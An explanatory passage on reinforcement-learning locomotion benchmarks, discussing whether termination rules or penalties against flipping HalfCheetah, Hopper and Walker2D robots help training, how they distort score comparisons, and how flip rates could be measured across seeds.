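In a separate test, Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed the walker and hopper for half a second and measured how far the robots travelled. They compared policies trained with termination after a fall, without termination, and with varied starting poses. Varied starts were important for the best results because they ensure that the robot practises from the ground, whereas removing the termination rule only lets it stay in the episode after a fall.

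Training from varied starting states may help HalfCheetah less than other robots. Reda and colleagues tested robots from random joint angles. Training on those angles raised Ant's score from 1,647 to 3,139 and also helped Hopper and Walker2D, but HalfCheetah did slightly worse. In general, a wider range of starting states slowed learning and lowered the final return.

Starting episodes with the agent on its back might help HalfCheetah much more, but those tests did not include such starts. If the starting pitch were drawn uniformly from all angles, a third of episodes would start beyond the 120-degree limit, and many others would start with the body partly tipped over.

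### Objections to posture rules

The most basic objection to a posture rule is that it gives the algorithm part of the solution. If the aim is to test whether an algorithm can discover running, a rule against flipping removes one of the traps the test should contain, so an algorithm that explores poorly may look as good as a better one. This matters less to someone who just wants a running robot, since they want it upright anyway.

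Posture rules also make scores hard to compare. A fixed penalty for each inverted step lowers the return of an agent that flips and recovers, but not of one that never flips. The Hopper term would raise every agent's return by up to 1,000 points per episode. The simplest solution is to train with the modified reward and also report the standard return from test episodes without the rule. Even then, the agent has been trained differently from one trained without the rule, so the score no longer measures what the algorithm can do on the standard task.

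Strict termination can also leave an agent unable to recover from a fall. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute the narrow skills of policies trained on the standard tasks partly to termination rules. A HalfCheetah trained with a 90-degree limit would have no experience of lying on its back, so if it later fell in the standard task, where the episode continues, it might stay on its back until the end. A moderate penalty avoids this problem because the agent can still learn to get up.

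Rules against flipping may also exclude good solutions. Zhang and colleagues' cartwheeling agents got about five times as much reward as runners, but a 90-degree limit would have ended the episode during their first cartwheel. This is a drawback only if the designer cares more about speed than about a running gait.

### Flip rates with and without a rule

None of these studies compares how often HalfCheetah agents flip with and without a posture rule across many seeds. Guzman and colleagues compared rewards for a planner, Xie and colleagues counted resets, and Buckner and Elango did not test their rule separately. Lonelyguyse1 released an upright SAC policy trained with an anti-flip guard, but it is a single run, and there is no matching run without the guard.

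If 30% of agents ended on their backs under the standard reward and 10% did with a penalty, a researcher would need about 62 agents in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. All the agents should take the final test without any rule against flipping. Otherwise, a termination rule would cut every inverted gait short and appear to have prevented it, even if the agents still flipped over.
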